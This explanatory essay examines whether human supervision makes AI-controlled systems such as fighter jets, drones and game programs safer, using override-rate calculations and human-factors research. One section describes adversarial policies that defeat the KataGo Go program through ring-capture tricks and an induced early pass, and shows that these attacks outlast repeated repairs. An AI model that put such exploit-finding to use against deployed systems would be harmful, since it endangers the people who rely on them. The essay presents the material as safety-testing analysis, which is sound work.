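Nobody has published the score of DARPA's test dogfights between AI and human pilots. In Breaking Defense's *In a 'world first,' DARPA project demonstrates AI dogfighting in real jet*, officials cite national security for withholding it, and DARPA's programme manager, Ryan Hefron, says that asking who won doesn't capture the nuance of the tests. He told Defense News that the purpose was to show that such programs could be tested safely. *An AI-controlled fighter jet with the Air Force secretary onboard* (Copp, 2024) reports that some AI versions on the aircraft were already beating human pilots. Without the number of fights, this shows only that the AI sometimes won.

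The 21 flights also tested more than one controller. Kohler writes that the teams changed more than 100,000 lines of flight-critical software over the course of the flights, and the pilots aboard switched between different AI agents to compare them. Even if one unchanged program had made all 21 flights without needing an intervention, the upper bound on its intervention rate would still be 13 per cent.

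The unused switch is good evidence that the pilots saw no danger they thought they had to stop. They were professionals with their own lives at stake, so their inaction is stronger evidence than that of a bored operator in an office. The unused switch also shows that an AI could get through demanding manoeuvres close to another jet under carefully prepared conditions, which was the purpose of the programme.

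But the switch shows only the dangers that a pilot noticed and acted on, so the AI may have come closer to an accident than anyone realised. The flights also don't establish that the pilots could have prevented an accident. If the jets were approaching each other at 1,200 miles per hour, they would have closed a gap of 2,000 feet in a little over a second. To find out whether the pilots would have intervened in time, the testers would have to introduce faults without warning, preferably in a simulator, and measure what happened.

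That the pilots never used the switch also doesn't show they were unnecessary. The testers chose manoeuvres knowing that someone could take over, and might have been more cautious otherwise. If the directors hear that a manufacturer's safety pilots never intervened, they should ask what would have justified intervening and whether the pilots ever came close.

### Air combat tests since 2023

When Air Force Secretary Frank Kendall flew in the X-62A in May 2024, the aircraft and its opponent came within 1,000 feet of each other. According to Copp, there had been about two dozen similar flights since the first dogfight. That is still a small number, and the software was again changing between flights.

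More recently, in April 2026, the AI flying the X-62A received live readings from an infrared sensor that detects another aircraft's heat. According to New Atlas' *X-62A completes first fully autonomous air intercepts via live sensors*, the X-62A and similar aircraft typically rely on simulated sensor data, and sometimes the target itself exists only as a data file. Lockheed Martin's *Skunk Works® Advances Sensor-Powered AI Fighter Intercept* (2026) reports 27 AI-controlled intercepts of a real T-38 jet in eight flights. An intercept requires the AI to fly into a tactical position relative to the target, which is a narrower task than winning a dogfight. The company doesn't say how many intercepts were attempted, so the success rate is unknown. But the tests do remove one of the most important differences between the simulator and real flight, because real sensor data is noisy and incomplete.

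At the same time, the test school tested rules that keep the AI within limits set by the user, as Kohler (2026) describes in *X-62 VISTA sets precedents with Mission Systems Upgrades*. Such limits make the aircraft safer without making the AI a better fighter, so a test that includes them evaluates the whole system. A manufacturer can't use a safe record achieved with automatic limits switched on as evidence that the controller alone is safe.

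By July 2026, AI was also flying a converted F-16 from the ordinary fleet, with a pilot aboard who could switch between human and AI control. James Valpiani, then a DARPA programme manager, said in the agency's announcement that "many hard questions remain" about how well combat AI performs and how far people can trust it in modern warfare (DARPA, 2026). The X-62A will keep flying, and pilots responsible for safety remain aboard. The Air Force has received more than 30 proposals for research flights in the 2027 and 2028 fiscal years, according to InternetUA's *Американський винищувач із ШІ готують до нових випробувань* (2026).

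### A table tennis robot against professionals

Table tennis is a more open physical test because the scores are public. Sony AI's Ace is a robot arm whose rally strokes come from a network trained by reinforcement learning. Gizmodo's *Watch Sony's AI Robot Compete With and Beat Elite Table Tennis Players* (2026) reports that in April 2025 Ace won three of five matches against elite players but lost both of its matches against professionals. Sony then gave it larger networks, stronger motors, faster ball detection and training data from the earlier matches.

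Sony AI's *What Happened After the Nature Paper* (2026) reports that Ace beat seven of eight professionals at least once between February and April 2026. The robot won every match against Miyuu Kihara, ranked 26th among women, and Miu Hirano, a former world number five with two Olympic silver medals in the team event. But it won only a third of its matches against a man named Ryuzaki and none against another named Ono, whose best ranking was 296th among men.

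Hirano estimated that Ace could rank in the top ten among women but around 50th among men, because a man with a better serve or more power might break through its defence. Her guess fits the losses, though a few matches can't confirm it.

The conditions probably helped Ace somewhat. All eight professionals were playing the robot for the first time. Hirano said she normally reads a human opponent's emotions and expectations, but could not do this with Ace. Players might do better after studying it for a month, although Ace would also have more data on them. Five of the nine sessions were internal assessments without external umpires, though not the matches against Kihara and Hirano.

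*Ace! Motion Planning of Professional-Level Table Tennis Serves with a Robot Arm* (2026) reports that the robot Ace won 51.5 to 58.7 per cent of the points it served in April 2026, compared with about 53 per cent for professionals playing each other. A player can lose more than four in ten points on serve and still win the match comfortably. A record of matches won is therefore a poor guide to how often something goes wrong, which matters in flying, where a single failure can cause an accident.

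### Opponents who search for a weakness

The professionals who played Ace were trying to win a match, not to find a kind of shot that its training had missed. Researchers have searched for such gaps in programs that play the board game Go far above human level.

In Go, two players take turns placing stones, and a player captures a group by surrounding it completely. KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program when the research began, learned mainly by playing against itself. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained a second program, the adversary, solely to beat KataGo, whose network stayed fixed. The adversary had no access to the network's internal workings, but it could submit any position, receive the network's response and use it to plan moves. Training the adversary took less than 14 per cent of the computing power used to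 train KataGo.

Their first adversary got KataGo to pass too early, which ended the game while the adversary was ahead on points. The researchers blocked this with a simple rule and trained again. The next adversary got KataGo to form a ring of connected stones, then surrounded the ring. KataGo did not detect the threat until it was too late to save the stones.

KataGo normally explores possible continuations before each move, and exploring more of them reduced its weakness but didn't remove it. Without this search, it lost all 1,048 games against the second adversary. When it explored 4,096 positions per move, enough to make it much stronger than the best human players, it lost 95.7 per cent. A refined attack won more than 97 per cent of games at superhuman settings. Even with 10 million positions per move, KataGo lost 72 per cent.

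The adversary is not a strong Go player. It beats KataGo, which beats professionals, but it loses to amateurs. A ranking based on ordinary games can't predict such a result.

A human expert also learned the method from the adversary's games and won 14 of 15 games against a top-ranked KataGo bot without help from a computer. The same attack worked on several other programs, including ELF OpenGo, according to *Vision transformer*, a page from the same research project. Wang and colleagues note that ELF OpenGo had won all 20 of its games against four of the world's top 30 professionals. Those wins put the upper bound on its loss rate at 14 per cent against opponents who play as professionals do, but that bound does not apply to an opponent who knows the attack.

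### Attempts to repair the Go programs

The obvious repair is to train the program on the kind of position that defeats it. KataGo's developer began doing so in December 2022 by starting a small share of its training games from positions with rings. *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) reports that the original adversary stopped winning, but that training it further produced new adversaries that won. One of them, which used a larger ring, beat the May 2024 version of KataGo in 56 per cent of games, even when KataGo explored 65,536 positions per move. Another led KataGo to give away two stones in a situation where a rule against repeating positions prevented it from recapturing. This attack won 91 per cent of games against the December 2023 version when KataGo searched less, though still enough to play at a superhuman level.

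The researchers next tried nine rounds of attack and defence, training KataGo against each new adversary and then training another adversary to beat the result. The final version handled all earlier adversaries well, but a new one, trained with less than 5 per cent of the defender's computing power, beat it in 81 per cent of games at 512 positions per move. The researchers also built a Go program around a different type of neural network, in case the original design was to blame, and the ring attack worked on that too.

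KataGo's developer offers an explanation in a comment on *Beyond the Board*, a post about this research. Rings are rare when the program plays against itself, so it sees too few to learn how they work. Their size, shape and surroundings also vary enormously, and what the network learns about one ring doesn't carry over well to others. A particular adversary exploits one or two of these flaws, leaving many more undiscovered.

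The repairs stopped known attacks, and some new attacks took more computing power to find or worked less well when KataGo searched deeply. But none of the three defences withstood an adversary trained specifically against it, and Tseng and colleagues kept that conclusion in the version published in 2025. The general problem still appears to be unsolved.

People still struggle to beat KataGo in ordinary play. In July 2026, the world's top-ranked player, Shin Jin-seo, beat it 2–1, but with a two-stone handicap in his favour. International Business Times' *World No. 1 Shin Jin-seo Beats AI KataGo 2-1* (2026) reports that he had said beforehand that beating AI in an even game was currently impossible. In The Korea Times' *Humans strike back* (2026), he says he still can't be confident of beating KataGo consistently with the handicap. KataGo can therefore be far better than every human in a normal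 game and still lose to a trick that an amateur could learn.

### Looking for the failure before the customer does

A parcel drone has no opponent searching for its controller's weak points, although someone with a laser pointer or a radio jammer could become one. Still, 100,000 flights will expose the drones to many combinations of weather, light, obstacles and worn parts, and some may be as rare in the training data as rings were in KataGo's games. A thousand more flights on the usual routes are unlikely to reveal these rare combinations.

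The directors can use the attackers' method to test the drone. An engineer can have a program vary the gusts, glare, sensor errors and motor faults in a simulator, keep the cases that bring the drone closest to a crash, and vary those further, instead of choosing test flights at random. The directors couldn't use the results to estimate how often the drone will crash, because the search deliberately picks unusual cases. They could learn how it crashes, and whether the cause could plausibly occur over a customer's street. The engineer would then have to reproduce the important cases with a real drone in a safe place, since simulators don't model every crash accurately.

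If the search finds nothing, the directors should ask how long it ran and which conditions it could vary. After any repair, the engineer has to run a new search on the repaired controller. Rerunning the old cases, a kind of test KataGo also passed, would show only that the drone now survives those cases.

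## Calculating whether a human override helps

No search will find every fault, so some of the company's drones will fail in flight. The directors' third question is whether overrides would reduce the total harm. The answer depends on four rates.

### Crashes prevented and crashes caused

A flight is a failure if it will crash unless someone overrides the controller, and sound otherwise. The failure rate, p, is the share of flights that are failures. The hit rate, h, is the share of failures in which the supervisor overrides, and the false-alarm rate, f, is the share of sound flights in which the supervisor overrides. We assume for now that every override is a takeover, and c is the share of takeovers that end in a crash.

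If nobody intervenes, a share p of all flights crash. With a supervisor, the missed failures still crash, and they make up p(1 − h) of all flights. The supervisor takes over in ph + (1 − p)f of all flights, and a share c of those crash too. Takeovers therefore reduce crashes if

p(1 − h) + c × (ph + (1 − p)f) < p

Subtracting p(1 − h) from both sides gives

c × (ph + (1 − p)f) < ph

and dividing by the share of flights with a takeover gives

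c < q, where q = ph / (ph + (1 − p)f)

Here q is the chance that a flight the supervisor takes over would have crashed if left alone, and c is the chance that it crashes under the supervisor's control. Taking over helps only if c is lower than q.

Suppose the controller fails once in 1,000 flights, and supervisors take over on 90 per cent of the flights where it fails and 1 per cent of the flights where it doesn't. The 90 per cent figure is optimistic, because people tend to watch a reliable machine less closely. In 100,000 flights a year, the controller fails on 100, and supervisors take over on 90 of those. They also take over on 999 of the other 99,900. Only 90 of their 1,089 takeovers were needed, so q is 8.3 per cent.

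If 5 per cent of takeovers end in a crash, the company has about 54 crashes after takeovers and 10 from missed failures. The total of 64 is well below the 100 it would have without supervisors. If 10 per cent of takeovers end in a crash, the total is 119, and the drones would be safer without supervisors.

### Why a better machine needs a better supervisor

Now suppose the manufacturer improves the controller until it fails once in 10,000 flights, while the supervisors perform as before. In 100,000 flights, they catch 9 of the 10 failures and still interrupt about 1,000 sound flights, so q falls to 0.9 per cent.

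| In 100,000 flights | Fails 1 in 1,000 | Fails 1 in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Crashes without a supervisor | 100 | 10 |
| Failures caught | 90 | 9 |
| Sound flights interrupted | 999 | 1,000 |
| Chance that a takeover was needed (q) | 8.3% | 0.9% |
| Total crashes if 1% of takeovers crash | 21 | 11 |
| Total crashes if 5% of takeovers crash | 64 | 51 |

On balance, supervisors who crash after 5 per cent of their takeovers prevented 36 crashes a year with the old controller but add 41 a year with the new one. Detecting more failures would hardly help, since catching all ten would only raise q from 0.9 to 1.0 per cent. To return q to 8.3 per cent, the supervisors would have to interrupt one sound flight in 1,000 instead of one in 100.

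A supervisor can be a worse pilot than the controller and still help. When failures are rare, q is roughly p × h/f. If supervisors took over at random, h would equal f and q would equal p, so they would have to crash less often than the controller. But these supervisors are 90 times as likely to take over in a failing flight as in a sound one, so they can crash up to about 90 times as often as the controller and still reduce the number of crashes.

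The directors assumed earlier that human pilots would crash on 50 of every 100,000 parcel flights, five times the new controller's rate. If takeovers were as safe as these pilots' ordinary flights, supervisors would cut the year's crashes from 10 to between one and two. But a takeover is harder than an ordinary flight, because it begins mid-manoeuvre, perhaps with a damaged drone, and the person who takes the controls may not have flown for months.

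A single value for c also does not reflect that a failing drone is harder to save than a sound one is to keep in the air. Suppose that after a takeover, half of the failing drones crash, along with 2 per cent of the sound ones. With the old controller, supervisors would then prevent 45 crashes and cause 20. With the new one, they would prevent four or five and still cause 20.

Proving that supervisors are good enough also gets harder. By the method used earlier for clean test records, the company would need about 35 takeovers in a row without a crash to show with 95 per cent confidence that c is below 8.3 per cent, and about 335 to show that it is below 0.9 per cent. Practice takeovers on healthy drones wouldn't prove this because they leave out the hard cases.

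### Landing the drone instead of steering it

Now suppose that supervisors never take the controls and only press the landing button. Assume first that landing always works and that a needless landing costs only a late parcel and a trip to fetch the drone. Aborts then pay if the crashes they prevent cost more than the needless landings:

cost of a crash / cost of a needless abort > (1 − p)f / (ph)

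With the old controller, supervisors prevent 90 crashes but cause 999 needless landings, so their aborts are worthwhile if a crash is more than about 11 times as bad as a needless landing. With the new controller, they prevent only 9 crashes and cause 1,000 needless landings, which raises the threshold to about 111 times as bad.

If a needless landing costs the company €50, a crash has to cost more than about €5,600 to justify the button. A drone that falls into a hedge may cost less than that, but one that falls on a person costs far more, so letting supervisors abort a flight can make sense even if their takeovers would do harm. The threshold is higher if landing often fails. If landing saves only half of the failing drones, the two ratios double to 22 and 222.

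The supervisor's wages are an additional cost. At twenty flights a day, watching 100,000 flights takes 5,000 working days, or about 56 days for each crash prevented with the old controller and 556 with the new one.

The calculation also assumes that a needless landing hurts nobody. But a thousand unplanned landings a year, some of them on roads or in playgrounds, could cause accidents. If one in 100 did, there would be ten accidents a year, as many as the new controller would have caused on its own. In that case the directors should treat landings like takeovers and compare the accident rate after an abort with q.

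### When the supervisor and the machine miss the same things

The hit rate in these formulas is the share of the controller's actual failures that the supervisor catches. Testing supervisors on invented faults may give a much higher rate, because the conditions that cause actual failures can also hinder the supervisor. For example, the company's supervisors watch the drone's camera feed, so low sun that washes out the image affects them and the controller at the same time.

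Suppose that glare causes half of the old controller's 100 failures, and that supervisors catch only 20 per cent of those but 90 per cent of the rest. They catch 10 glare failures and 45 others, a hit rate of 55 per cent, and q is 5.2 per cent. The manufacturer then fixes every fault except the glare. The controller now fails half as often, but supervisors catch only 10 of the 50 remaining failures. This cuts q by a factor of five, to 1 per cent, because the manufacturer removed the failures that people were good at catching.

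A supervisor is most useful when the machine's mistakes look obvious to a person. The Go program that beat KataGo by surrounding a ring of stones loses to amateurs, so an amateur supervising KataGo might have prevented some of those losses. For the drones, a second camera on the ground could help more than closer supervision, since it would give people a view that doesn't fail when the controller's does.

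### Experiments with people and AI together

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 370 results from 106 experiments on whether a person and an AI system do better together than apart. Each experiment reported the performance of people alone, AI alone and the two combined. The paper expressed each result as Hedges' g, the difference between two average scores divided by the typical spread of the scores.

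Combinations of people and AI did better than people alone, with an average g of 0.64. They did worse than whichever of the two was better alone, with an average g of −0.23 and a 95 per cent confidence interval from −0.39 to −0.07. The combination beat both when people were better than the AI (g = 0.46), but adding a person made the result worse when the AI was better (g = −0.54).

In one of the experiments, adding human judgement to an AI system lowered accuracy on one task and raised it on another. Participants saw the AI's answer before giving their own. The AI was 73 per cent accurate on each task, and the interface and pool of participants were also the same. In spotting fake hotel reviews, people were right 55 per cent of the time alone and 69 per cent with the AI, four points below the AI alone. In classifying pictures of birds, people were right 81 per cent of the time alone and 90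 per cent with the AI.

A hotel review is either fake or genuine, so reversing the AI's answer either corrects a mistake or introduces one. Because the combined score fell below 73 per cent, participants must have reversed more right answers than wrong ones. In the terms used above, q was below one half, and overrides in this task improve the score only when q is above one half.

Vaccaro and colleagues suspect that people who are worse at a task are also worse at judging when to trust the machine. Showing people the AI's confidence or an explanation of its answer made no significant difference on average, which gives companies reason to doubt that a better display will fix their supervision.

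These results apply only partly to drones. The experiments date from 2020 to mid-2023, so they involve older AI systems. About 85 per cent of the results come from tasks in which people chose from a fixed set of options, which is very different from regaining control of a falling aircraft. In more than 95 per cent of the systems, the person made the final decision every time, whereas a drone supervisor steps in only occasionally. The results also varied greatly between experiments.

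Most of the scores measured accuracy or something like it, and accuracy counts every mistake equally. Vaccaro and colleagues point out that a person may be worth having beside a more accurate machine if they prevent rare but very serious errors. This is the argument for the landing button, and it can hold even if the person lowers average accuracy.

The AI was equally accurate on reviews and birds, so the split came from the people. The data therefore don't support the inference in *Humanwashing* (Wilson, Swana and colleagues, 2026) that better models may lead to poorer outcomes. In the drone example with a crash after 5 per cent of takeovers, the better controller reduces the company's total from 64 crashes to 51. The reduction would have been much larger if the supervisors had left the drones alone. The total would rise only if the better machine also made its supervisors much worse.

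### What happened to human and engine chess teams

Chess is the best-known case of people helping a machine that could already beat them. Eight "freestyle" tournaments held from 2005 to 2008 were open to people, chess programs (engines) and teams of both, often called centaurs. Shoresh and Loewenstein (2024), in *Modeling the Centaur*, report that centaurs consistently won, although the engines were already superhuman.

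The former world champion Garry Kasparov described the 2005 event in *The Chess Master and the Computer* (2010). A strong player with a weak laptop outplayed Hydra, a supercomputer built for chess. The winners were two American amateurs who ran three computers at once, and Kasparov attributed their win to their skill at directing the machines to analyze the right positions deeply.

The evidence from move quality is less clear than the evidence from placings. *Freestyle Chess Versus Computers Alone* uses a stronger engine from 2013 to evaluate about 850 freestyle performances and as many by computers from the same years. Freestyle entrants made up 85 of the top 100 when ranked by how often their moves matched the engine's. When ranked by the average size of their errors, they did slightly worse than the computers.

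The teams' advantage didn't come mainly from being good at chess. *Artificial Intelligence and the Changing Sources of Competitive Advantage* (Krakowski, Luger and Raisch, 2023) followed the same players through ordinary, centaur and engine-only tournaments. Once engines entered, skill at choosing, tuning and working with them predicted the results, and a player's strength at chess no longer did. The two skills were unrelated or even negatively related.

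In correspondence chess, players have days for each move and may use engines. Jon Edwards, who won the 32nd world championship, describes in *Artificial intelligence and correspondence chess* (2023) how he used to win by researching positions more thoroughly than his opponents. In one game, the engines of the time recommended castling because it kept an extra pawn, but it led to a drawn endgame. Edwards found a rook move that led to a won endgame, which was too many moves ahead for the engines to calculate.

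Edwards says neural-network engines have almost ended such wins. He took the title with only two more wins than losses, and one of his wins came from an opponent's clerical error. In the next final, which ended in August 2025, the players drew 126 of 136 games. Tani (2025) explains in *Report of the Title Tournament Commissioner* that one player's death decided the other ten, and that ten people now share the title.

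All those draws don't prove that the people contributed nothing, because no engine played alone. Good play by both sides may lead to a draw, which would leave little for anyone to add. But if some finalists' ideas were still much better than others', one would expect at least a few games to be won on the board. Marginal Revolution's *"Centaur chess" is now run by computers* (2024) reports that a program now even decides which engine to trust, a job people used to do.

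Shoresh and Loewenstein reproduced the decline in a chess simulation. They paired a program trained to play like a strong amateur with an engine that had learned only from playing itself. When the two disagreed, a manager program chose between their moves. One manager was trained to recognise which partner to trust. Under it, two partners of about equal strength scored 54 per cent against an opponent they had scored 40 and 35 per cent against alone. The team still gained a little when the engine was somewhat stronger. With the two strongest engines, the team did no better than the engine alone, even when an expert chess engine served as manager.

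An "oracle" manager, which could simulate the opponent's replies in advance, still got better results from these unequal teams by choosing the weaker partner only rarely, at moments that mattered a great deal. No manager without the oracle's unfair knowledge could tell when the weaker player would help. A drone supervisor has much the same difficulty knowing when to override a system that fails on ten of 100,000 flights.

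Ciancarini and Pareschi (2026), in *What Counts as Strategic Reasoning?*, call human intervention an "asymmetric error channel" when the machine outperforms the person. As the machine gets better, a person has fewer chances to improve its choices but just as many to make them worse. They add that people may still be valuable in setting objectives, choosing tools and handling exceptions.

### Letting the machine choose the cases

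If the machine can detect when it is likely to be wrong, a supervisor can concentrate on those cases instead of watching every flight. An override is more likely to be justified in those cases because the failure rate is higher.

Jain, Bridgers and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested this on fact-checking in *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025). They built an AI system that searched the web and judged whether sentences written by another AI were accurate. They ran it 50 times on each sentence, took the most common verdict, and used the share of runs that gave that verdict as the system's confidence. On 1,918 sentences, the AI was right 87.7 per cent of the time. People recruited online were right 75.1 per cent of the time individually and 80.6 per cent by majority vote.

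The researchers then gave people the 280 sentences on which the AI's confidence was 62 per cent or less. On these, the AI was right 60.5 per cent of the time and the people's majority vote was right 71.3 per cent of the time. Using the human verdicts for these sentences and the AI's for all the others raised overall accuracy to 89.3 per cent, which is about 30 more correct verdicts than the AI achieved alone. This gain may be slightly overstated, because the researchers picked one of the best-performing cut-offs using the same sentences on which they measured the gain.

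Help from the AI raised overall accuracy further, to 91.3 per cent, but only when people saw the search results and quotations it had found and not its reasoning or verdict. When they saw the verdict with the reasoning or the confidence score, they followed it too often when it was wrong. In a later round with more practised participants, dividing the work was still more accurate than using the AI alone, but the quotations no longer helped. Showing the AI's full output, with its verdict and confidence, made people less accurate.

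According to Jain and colleagues, the approach succeeded because the AI's confidence matched its accuracy fairly well and the sentences that were hard for the AI were not equally hard for people. So the experiment doesn't contradict the losses that Vaccaro and colleagues found. The AI was better overall, but Jain and colleagues had identified a part of the task in which people were better, and they used people only for that part.

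The same method could change the result for the improved drone. Suppose its software flags 1,000 of the 100,000 flights as doubtful, and these include 6 of the 10 failures. Supervisors who watch only the flagged flights, with the same hit and false-alarm rates as before, would take over about 15 times a year. Five or six of those takeovers would be needed, so q would be about 35 per cent. Even if 5 per cent of takeovers ended in a crash, the company would have between five and six crashes a year, compared with 10 without supervisors and 51 with supervisors watching every flight.

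This depends on supervisors staying calm. A supervisor who knows that a flight has been flagged may be quicker to take over. If supervisors took over in 10 per cent of the flagged flights that were sound, instead of 1 per cent, q would fall to about 5 per cent and the benefit would almost disappear.

There also has to be a warning early enough for someone to use it. The fact-checkers could take their time, and several could vote on one sentence. MonoRace's control network treats every position estimate as exact, so another part of the software would have to give the warning. The company could do some of the sorting before take-off, using the weather forecast and the age of the parts. But in this example, the other four failures happen on unwatched flights that the software classifies as safe.

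## Whether a supervisor can notice a failure and act in time

The calculations so far mostly assumed that supervisors override on 90 per cent of the flights that would otherwise crash. To do that, a supervisor has to notice that something is wrong, choose to override, and do it early enough for the drone to respond. If only timely overrides count as hits, the hit rate is the product of three chances:

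h = P(notices) × P(chooses to override, having noticed) × P(acts in time, having chosen)

If a supervisor has an 80 per cent chance of succeeding at each of three independent steps, the chance of succeeding at all three is only 51 per cent. A 90 per cent chance overall requires about 97 per cent at each step.

### A time budget for one override

An override prevents a crash only if all of its stages fit into the time between the first visible sign of trouble and the crash:

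signal delays + noticing + understanding + deciding + acting + the machine's response < time until the crash

The signal delays are the time the picture takes to reach the screen and the time the command takes to reach the drone. The machine's response time is how long it needs to brake, land or open a parachute.

A supervisor has very little time to react when a racing drone fails. Kaufmann and colleagues give 220 milliseconds as the average reaction time of expert pilots. In that time, MonoRace at its top speed of 28 metres per second covers about six metres, and its network issues 110 motor commands. Even if the drone then braked at five times the force of gravity, it would need another eight metres to stop. The 220-millisecond figure is also for people who are already flying and concentrating, not for someone who has watched quietly for an hour.

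On the flight where interference corrupted most of MonoRace's camera images, the drone flew just over 25 metres without a usable image before it crashed. At top speed, it covers that distance in 0.9 seconds. An expert ready to press the stop button might just have had time to stop it, but only by reacting to the first corrupt images. MonoRace finished the course on another flight with half its images corrupt, so a supervisor who always reacted that early would also have stopped flights that would have succeeded.

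The company's parcel drones fly more slowly. Suppose they cruise at 15 metres per second, 60 metres above the ground, and carry a parachute that needs the last 20 metres of a fall to open. These are four ways a flight could go wrong:

| Failure | Time until the crash | Drone's response | Left for delays and the supervisor |
|---|---|---|---|
| The drone misses a turn, 30 m from a wall | 2.0 s | 1.5 s to brake | 0.5 s |
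| All motors stop | 3.5 s | 0.6 s for the parachute | 2.9 s |
| The drone drifts at 0.5 m/s towards a building 20 m away | 40 s | 1 s to stop | 39 s |
| The battery will be empty in four minutes | 240 s | 60 s to land | 180 s |

If the picture and the command each take 0.2 seconds to arrive, the supervisor has 0.1 seconds to deal with the wall and 2.5 seconds to deal with the motors. The same supervisor may therefore have too little time to act on one failure and plenty of time to act on another.

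### How long drivers take to take over

Nobody seems to have measured takeover times for parcel-drone supervisors on a large scale, but many studies have measured them in automated driving. *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) combined 129 studies with 4,556 participants. Takeover time ran from the alert, or from the critical event if there was no alert, until the driver braked, steered or pressed a button. Average takeover times in the 520 experimental conditions ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds, with a mean of 2.72 seconds.

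Part of this range comes from how much time drivers believed they had. In the slowest condition, drivers had a 60-second countdown and used about a third of it. In urgent situations, they took over in 2.25 seconds on average. A driver who took a long time may therefore have been able to take over faster, and Zhang and colleagues call for research that separates ability from motivation.

Drivers holding a phone or another device took 1.33 seconds longer on average to take over. Drivers were about 0.6 seconds faster with an alert than without one, and in a handful of studies they were 1.4 seconds faster with a sound or vibration than with a purely visual alert. They were also a second faster the second time they had to take over in the same experiment. The company's supervisors will rarely benefit from such practice, because failures will seldom come close together.

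Touching the controls is also only the start of a takeover. In the experiment in *The Identification of Non-Driving Activities with Associated Implication on the Take-Over Process*, drivers with nothing else to do had their hands on the wheel after about 1.3 seconds but needed about 4.2 seconds to bring the car back to a safe position. Drivers who had been watching videos needed 4.7 seconds. *Driver Takeovers and Longitudinal Responses Analysis from Naturalistic Driving* (2026) notes that takeover time alone doesn't show how safe a takeover is, because the driver's understanding of the situation also affects its quality. An abort avoids some of this difficulty because the supervisor doesn't have to steer afterwards.

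Averages also hide the slow responses. Liang, Calvert and van Lint (2026), in *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions*, reviewed 100 articles and found that takeover times are typically right-skewed, meaning that a minority of drivers take much longer than the average. Suppose that supervisors average 2.72 seconds and that the slowest one in twenty takes at least twice as long. If their times follow a log-normal curve, a common skewed shape, about 40 per cent of responses would take longer than the average, so a designer who allowed only the average time would leave too little time for them. Allowing enough time for 95 per cent of responses would require about 5.5 seconds.

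Warnings can also come too early. Liang and colleagues report that outcomes improve when drivers get somewhat more time than they need, but get worse when that time is unnecessarily long. Drivers may take a very early warning for a false alarm and ignore it.

Almost all the studies in the meta-analysis used simulators, and their participants generally knew the experiment was about automated driving. Liang and colleagues point out that takeover times in real cars can differ substantially. They cite 1,143 takeovers reported by four vehicle manufacturers, whose average times ranged from 0.83 to 3.10 seconds. The directors can use these figures as a rough guide, but will have to time their own supervisors on their own screens and radio links.

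### Patriot crews with a minute to decide

More time doesn't help much if the supervisor can't tell what is happening. During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, US Patriot air-defence batteries shot down a British Tornado and then a US Navy F-18, killing three airmen. Hawley (2017), who worked with Patriot for more than 35 years as an Army psychologist, explains in *Patriot Wars* that the system has a semi-automatic mode, in which it fires only if an operator authorises it, and an automatic mode, in which it fires unless an operator stops it.

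The Tornado was descending towards its base in Kuwait when Patriot's computer classified it as a radar-homing (anti-radiation) missile heading for the battery. According to the British Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004), the Patriot crew had about one minute to decide whether to engage, and they launched a missile. The Cove, an Australian Army website, gives three minutes from the classification to the Tornado's destruction, including the Patriot missile's flight.

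One minute is about 22 times the average takeover time in the driving studies. The battery's crew mainly lacked information that contradicted the computer. The Tornado's transponder should have identified it as friendly, but it had a fault that the Tornado's crew didn't know about. The battery could have checked a second, unencrypted code, but nobody had loaded the codes for it. The battery's communications equipment was still on the way from the United States, so its crew couldn't see the wider picture of the airspace. The computer's criteria for an anti-radiation missile were also very broad, because they covered types from around the world rather than those Iraq was likely to have.

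The crew's training made it harder to doubt the classification. The Ministry of Defence says Patriot crews learned to react quickly, engage early and trust the system, and that their training hadn't focused on identifying false alarms. If the crew had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the aircraft as its flight path changed.

Trusting the system was a reasonable policy for a heavy missile attack, but in Iraq friendly aircraft far outnumbered enemy missiles. The US Defense Science Board (2005) counted nine engagements of ballistic missiles and some 41,000 flights by coalition aircraft, or more than 4,000 friendly flights for every enemy missile. If the computer misclassified one friendly flight in 4,000 as a missile, about half of the threats it reported would be friendly aircraft.

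After the Tornado was shot down, commanders tried to add a human check. They left the system in automatic mode but put the launchers on standby, so that nothing could fire until someone made a launcher ready. Radar interference then produced a false track of a ballistic missile. The officer in charge at battalion level ordered the launchers to ready, intending only to prepare. Hawley writes that the officer either didn't know that the batteries were in automatic mode or forgot it in the heat of the moment. Because they were in that mode, his order was enough to make the first available launcher fire. With no ballistic missile to hit, its missile homed in on the F-18.

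The Army later changed its training to include similar incidents and taught operators to question the computer's classifications. Hawley reports that similar mistakes still happened in operational tests, particularly when events departed from the script and operators faced something they hadn't trained for.

### Watching for something that rarely happens

The general who asked Hawley's laboratory to investigate described the job as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". He wanted to know how to make operators vigilant at the right moment. Psychologists had been studying that problem since the Second World War, when radar operators on anti-submarine patrols were missing signals on their screens.

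Norman Mackworth, a British psychologist, reproduced the problem in the laboratory and published the results in *The Breakdown of Vigilance during Prolonged Visual Search* (1948). His participants sat alone for two hours watching a pointer move around a blank clock face, one step per second. Twelve times in each half-hour, at irregular intervals, the pointer jumped two steps and they had to press a key. The double jumps were easy to see if they were paying attention, but participants missed roughly 15 per cent of them in the first half-hour and more than 25 per cent in each later one.

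Mackworth's participants had 24 signals an hour to detect. A supervisor who watches 20 of the company's flights a day sees a real failure only about once every 50 working days with the old controller, and about once every 500 with the improved one.

People also miss more targets when targets are rare, even in short tasks. For *Rare Items Often Missed in Visual Searches* (2005), Jeremy Wolfe, Todd Horowitz and Naomi Kenner asked volunteers to look for tools among overlapping pictures of everyday objects, a task that resembled searching X-rays of luggage. The volunteers missed 7 per cent of the tools when half of the images contained one, and 30 per cent when one image in 100 did.

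In later experiments, Wolfe and colleagues (2007) concluded that when targets are rare, people demand stronger evidence before they report one, though their eyesight and knowledge of the targets don't get worse. This is sensible if the aim is to be right as often as possible, since someone who always answers "nothing there" is right 99 times in 100, but it is a poor policy if a miss can kill someone. Mathias Fleck and Stephen Mitroff (2007) objected that many such misses were slips by people who had got used to pressing the "no" key, and found far fewer misses when volunteers could correct their last answer. But Wolfe's group found that with more realistic luggage images, people still missed many targets even when they could correct their answers. When someone is supervising a drone, a correction a few seconds later may also come too late.

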